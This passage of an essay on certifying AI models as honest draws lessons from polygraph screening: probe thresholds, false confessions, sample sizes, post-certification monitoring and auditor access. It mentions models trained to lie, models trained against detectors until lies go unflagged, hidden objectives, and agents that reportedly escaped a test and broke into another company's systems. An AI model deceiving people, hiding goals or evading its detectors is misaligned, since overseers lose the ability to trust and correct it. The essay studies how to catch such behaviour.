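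Seth and Sankarapu want an independent body to set minimum scores that the developer and verifier cannot lower. One minimum is a probe AUROC of 0.95, which they base on published results that match those of Apollo Research's probe. But that probe did much worse on models trained to lie, and even a detector with a high AUROC may catch few lies when false alarms must be rare. A certifier should instead require the detector to catch a minimum share of lies at a fixed rate of false alarms.

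Polygraph agencies counted admissions as successes, but people sometimes confess falsely, and so do AI models. A certifier should count a model's confession as a detected lie only after confirming it with logs or training records.

The same caution applies when an assessment finds other problems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested an assessment process that uses interviews and documents. They applied it to a business document tool and a housing allocation tool, and also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process could identify problems specific to each system. That makes it useful, but they would need to test it on systems with known faults to learn how many it misses.

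The CIA's investigators relaxed after Aldrich Ames passed his second polygraph. A buyer who sees a certificate of honesty may do the same, especially if it is the simple market signal that Papakonstantinou and colleagues want. Suppose a certifier who would recognize any lie holds 3,000 realistic conversations with a model and finds no lies. A model that lied in one in 1,000 conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting this result. If people had a million conversations a day with that model, it would lie in about 1,000 of them.

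A certificate should therefore state how much testing was done, and companies should not monitor a model less closely because it is certified. Brundage and colleagues give a carefully worded sample conclusion, which states the length of the evaluation and the type of access, and claims only that the auditors found no evidence of a particular ability.

### Missing results and untested substitutes

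US agencies have never published error rates for polygraph screening. AI certifiers could also fail to learn their error rates if they stop checking models after certifying them. They should keep monitoring the models they pass, publish any lies discovered later, and report tests that developers failed. The adjudicators that Evans and colleagues propose could supply some of this evidence. So could organizations that try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use, much as consumer groups test products.

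Outsiders also need enough access to find out what went wrong. According to Goyal and colleagues, only one external team investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The team's three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A certifier under such limits could not learn much from its mistakes.

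Restricting one method can also send buyers to another that is no better proven, as when American employers turned to written honesty tests after 1988. If a regulator restricted only probes, developers might switch to an AI judge that reads transcripts, and they might call its output a "reliability score". Rules should therefore cover any claim that a model does not deceive people, whatever method or name the seller uses.

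### How far models resemble people taking a polygraph test

Researchers can test many copies of a model and examine its activations. They can also mix models built to lie with honest ones and count how many of the lying models an assessor finds, whereas polygraph researchers have never been able to create spies for a field trial. Goyal and colleagues describe such an exercise. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

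These advantages have limits. If a detector misreads something that all copies of a model share, testing 1,000 copies will only repeat the mistake. Researchers also cannot always be sure that a model believes what they trained it to hide, so some of the statements they count as lies may not be lies.

Developers can prepare a model for a test far more thoroughly than a spy can prepare for a polygraph. They can train it against a detector until the detector no longer flags its lies. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that any verification procedure creates pressure to train models to pass. Requiring several kinds of evidence makes this harder, but a certifier also needs some tests that the developer has never seen.

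A developer can also change a model the day after certification. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded after a significant change, but people don't agree on which changes are significant. Evans and colleagues pointed out that users have no general way to check that a remote computer is running the certified version. They suggested running the model on a trusted third party's hardware, or inspecting companies occasionally and severely punishing any that swap in a different model.

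Mistakes also have different consequences for people and AI models. A truthful person who fails a polygraph test may lose a career, while a developer whose honest model fails loses time and money. Certifiers can therefore justify stricter cut-offs for models than agencies can for people, although small companies may struggle with the cost of repeated tests. A false pass may do more harm with a model, because it applies to every copy and affects everyone who uses one.

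### Certify now or wait

The best argument for certifying with imperfect tools is that people already have to decide which models to trust, and most of their information comes from the companies selling them. Even a limited outside check can expose a careless or exaggerated claim. Assessors would also gain experience and collect results that help improve the tests. Evans and colleagues expected standards to start low and rise as AI improved.

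Evans and colleagues, however, thought that the first rules for AI truthfulness might persist for decades, and saw this as a reason to design them carefully now. The polygraph's history makes this prospect less attractive. By 2003, when the National Research Council found the test too inaccurate for employee screening, agencies had examiners, schools and routines that depended on it, and most kept using it. Assessors could similarly come to earn their living from a weak honesty certificate, and officials could come to rely on it.

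The two sides may be arguing about different certificates. An assessor can already compare an agent's reports with logs of what it did and certify how often they matched, for one version of the agent and one kind of work. This check needs no lie detector, and other assessors could repeat it. Certifying that a model has no hidden goals and would not lie about them is a much larger claim, and it should wait until detectors have found lies in blind trials, on models and kinds of lies that the detectors' makers had not seen.
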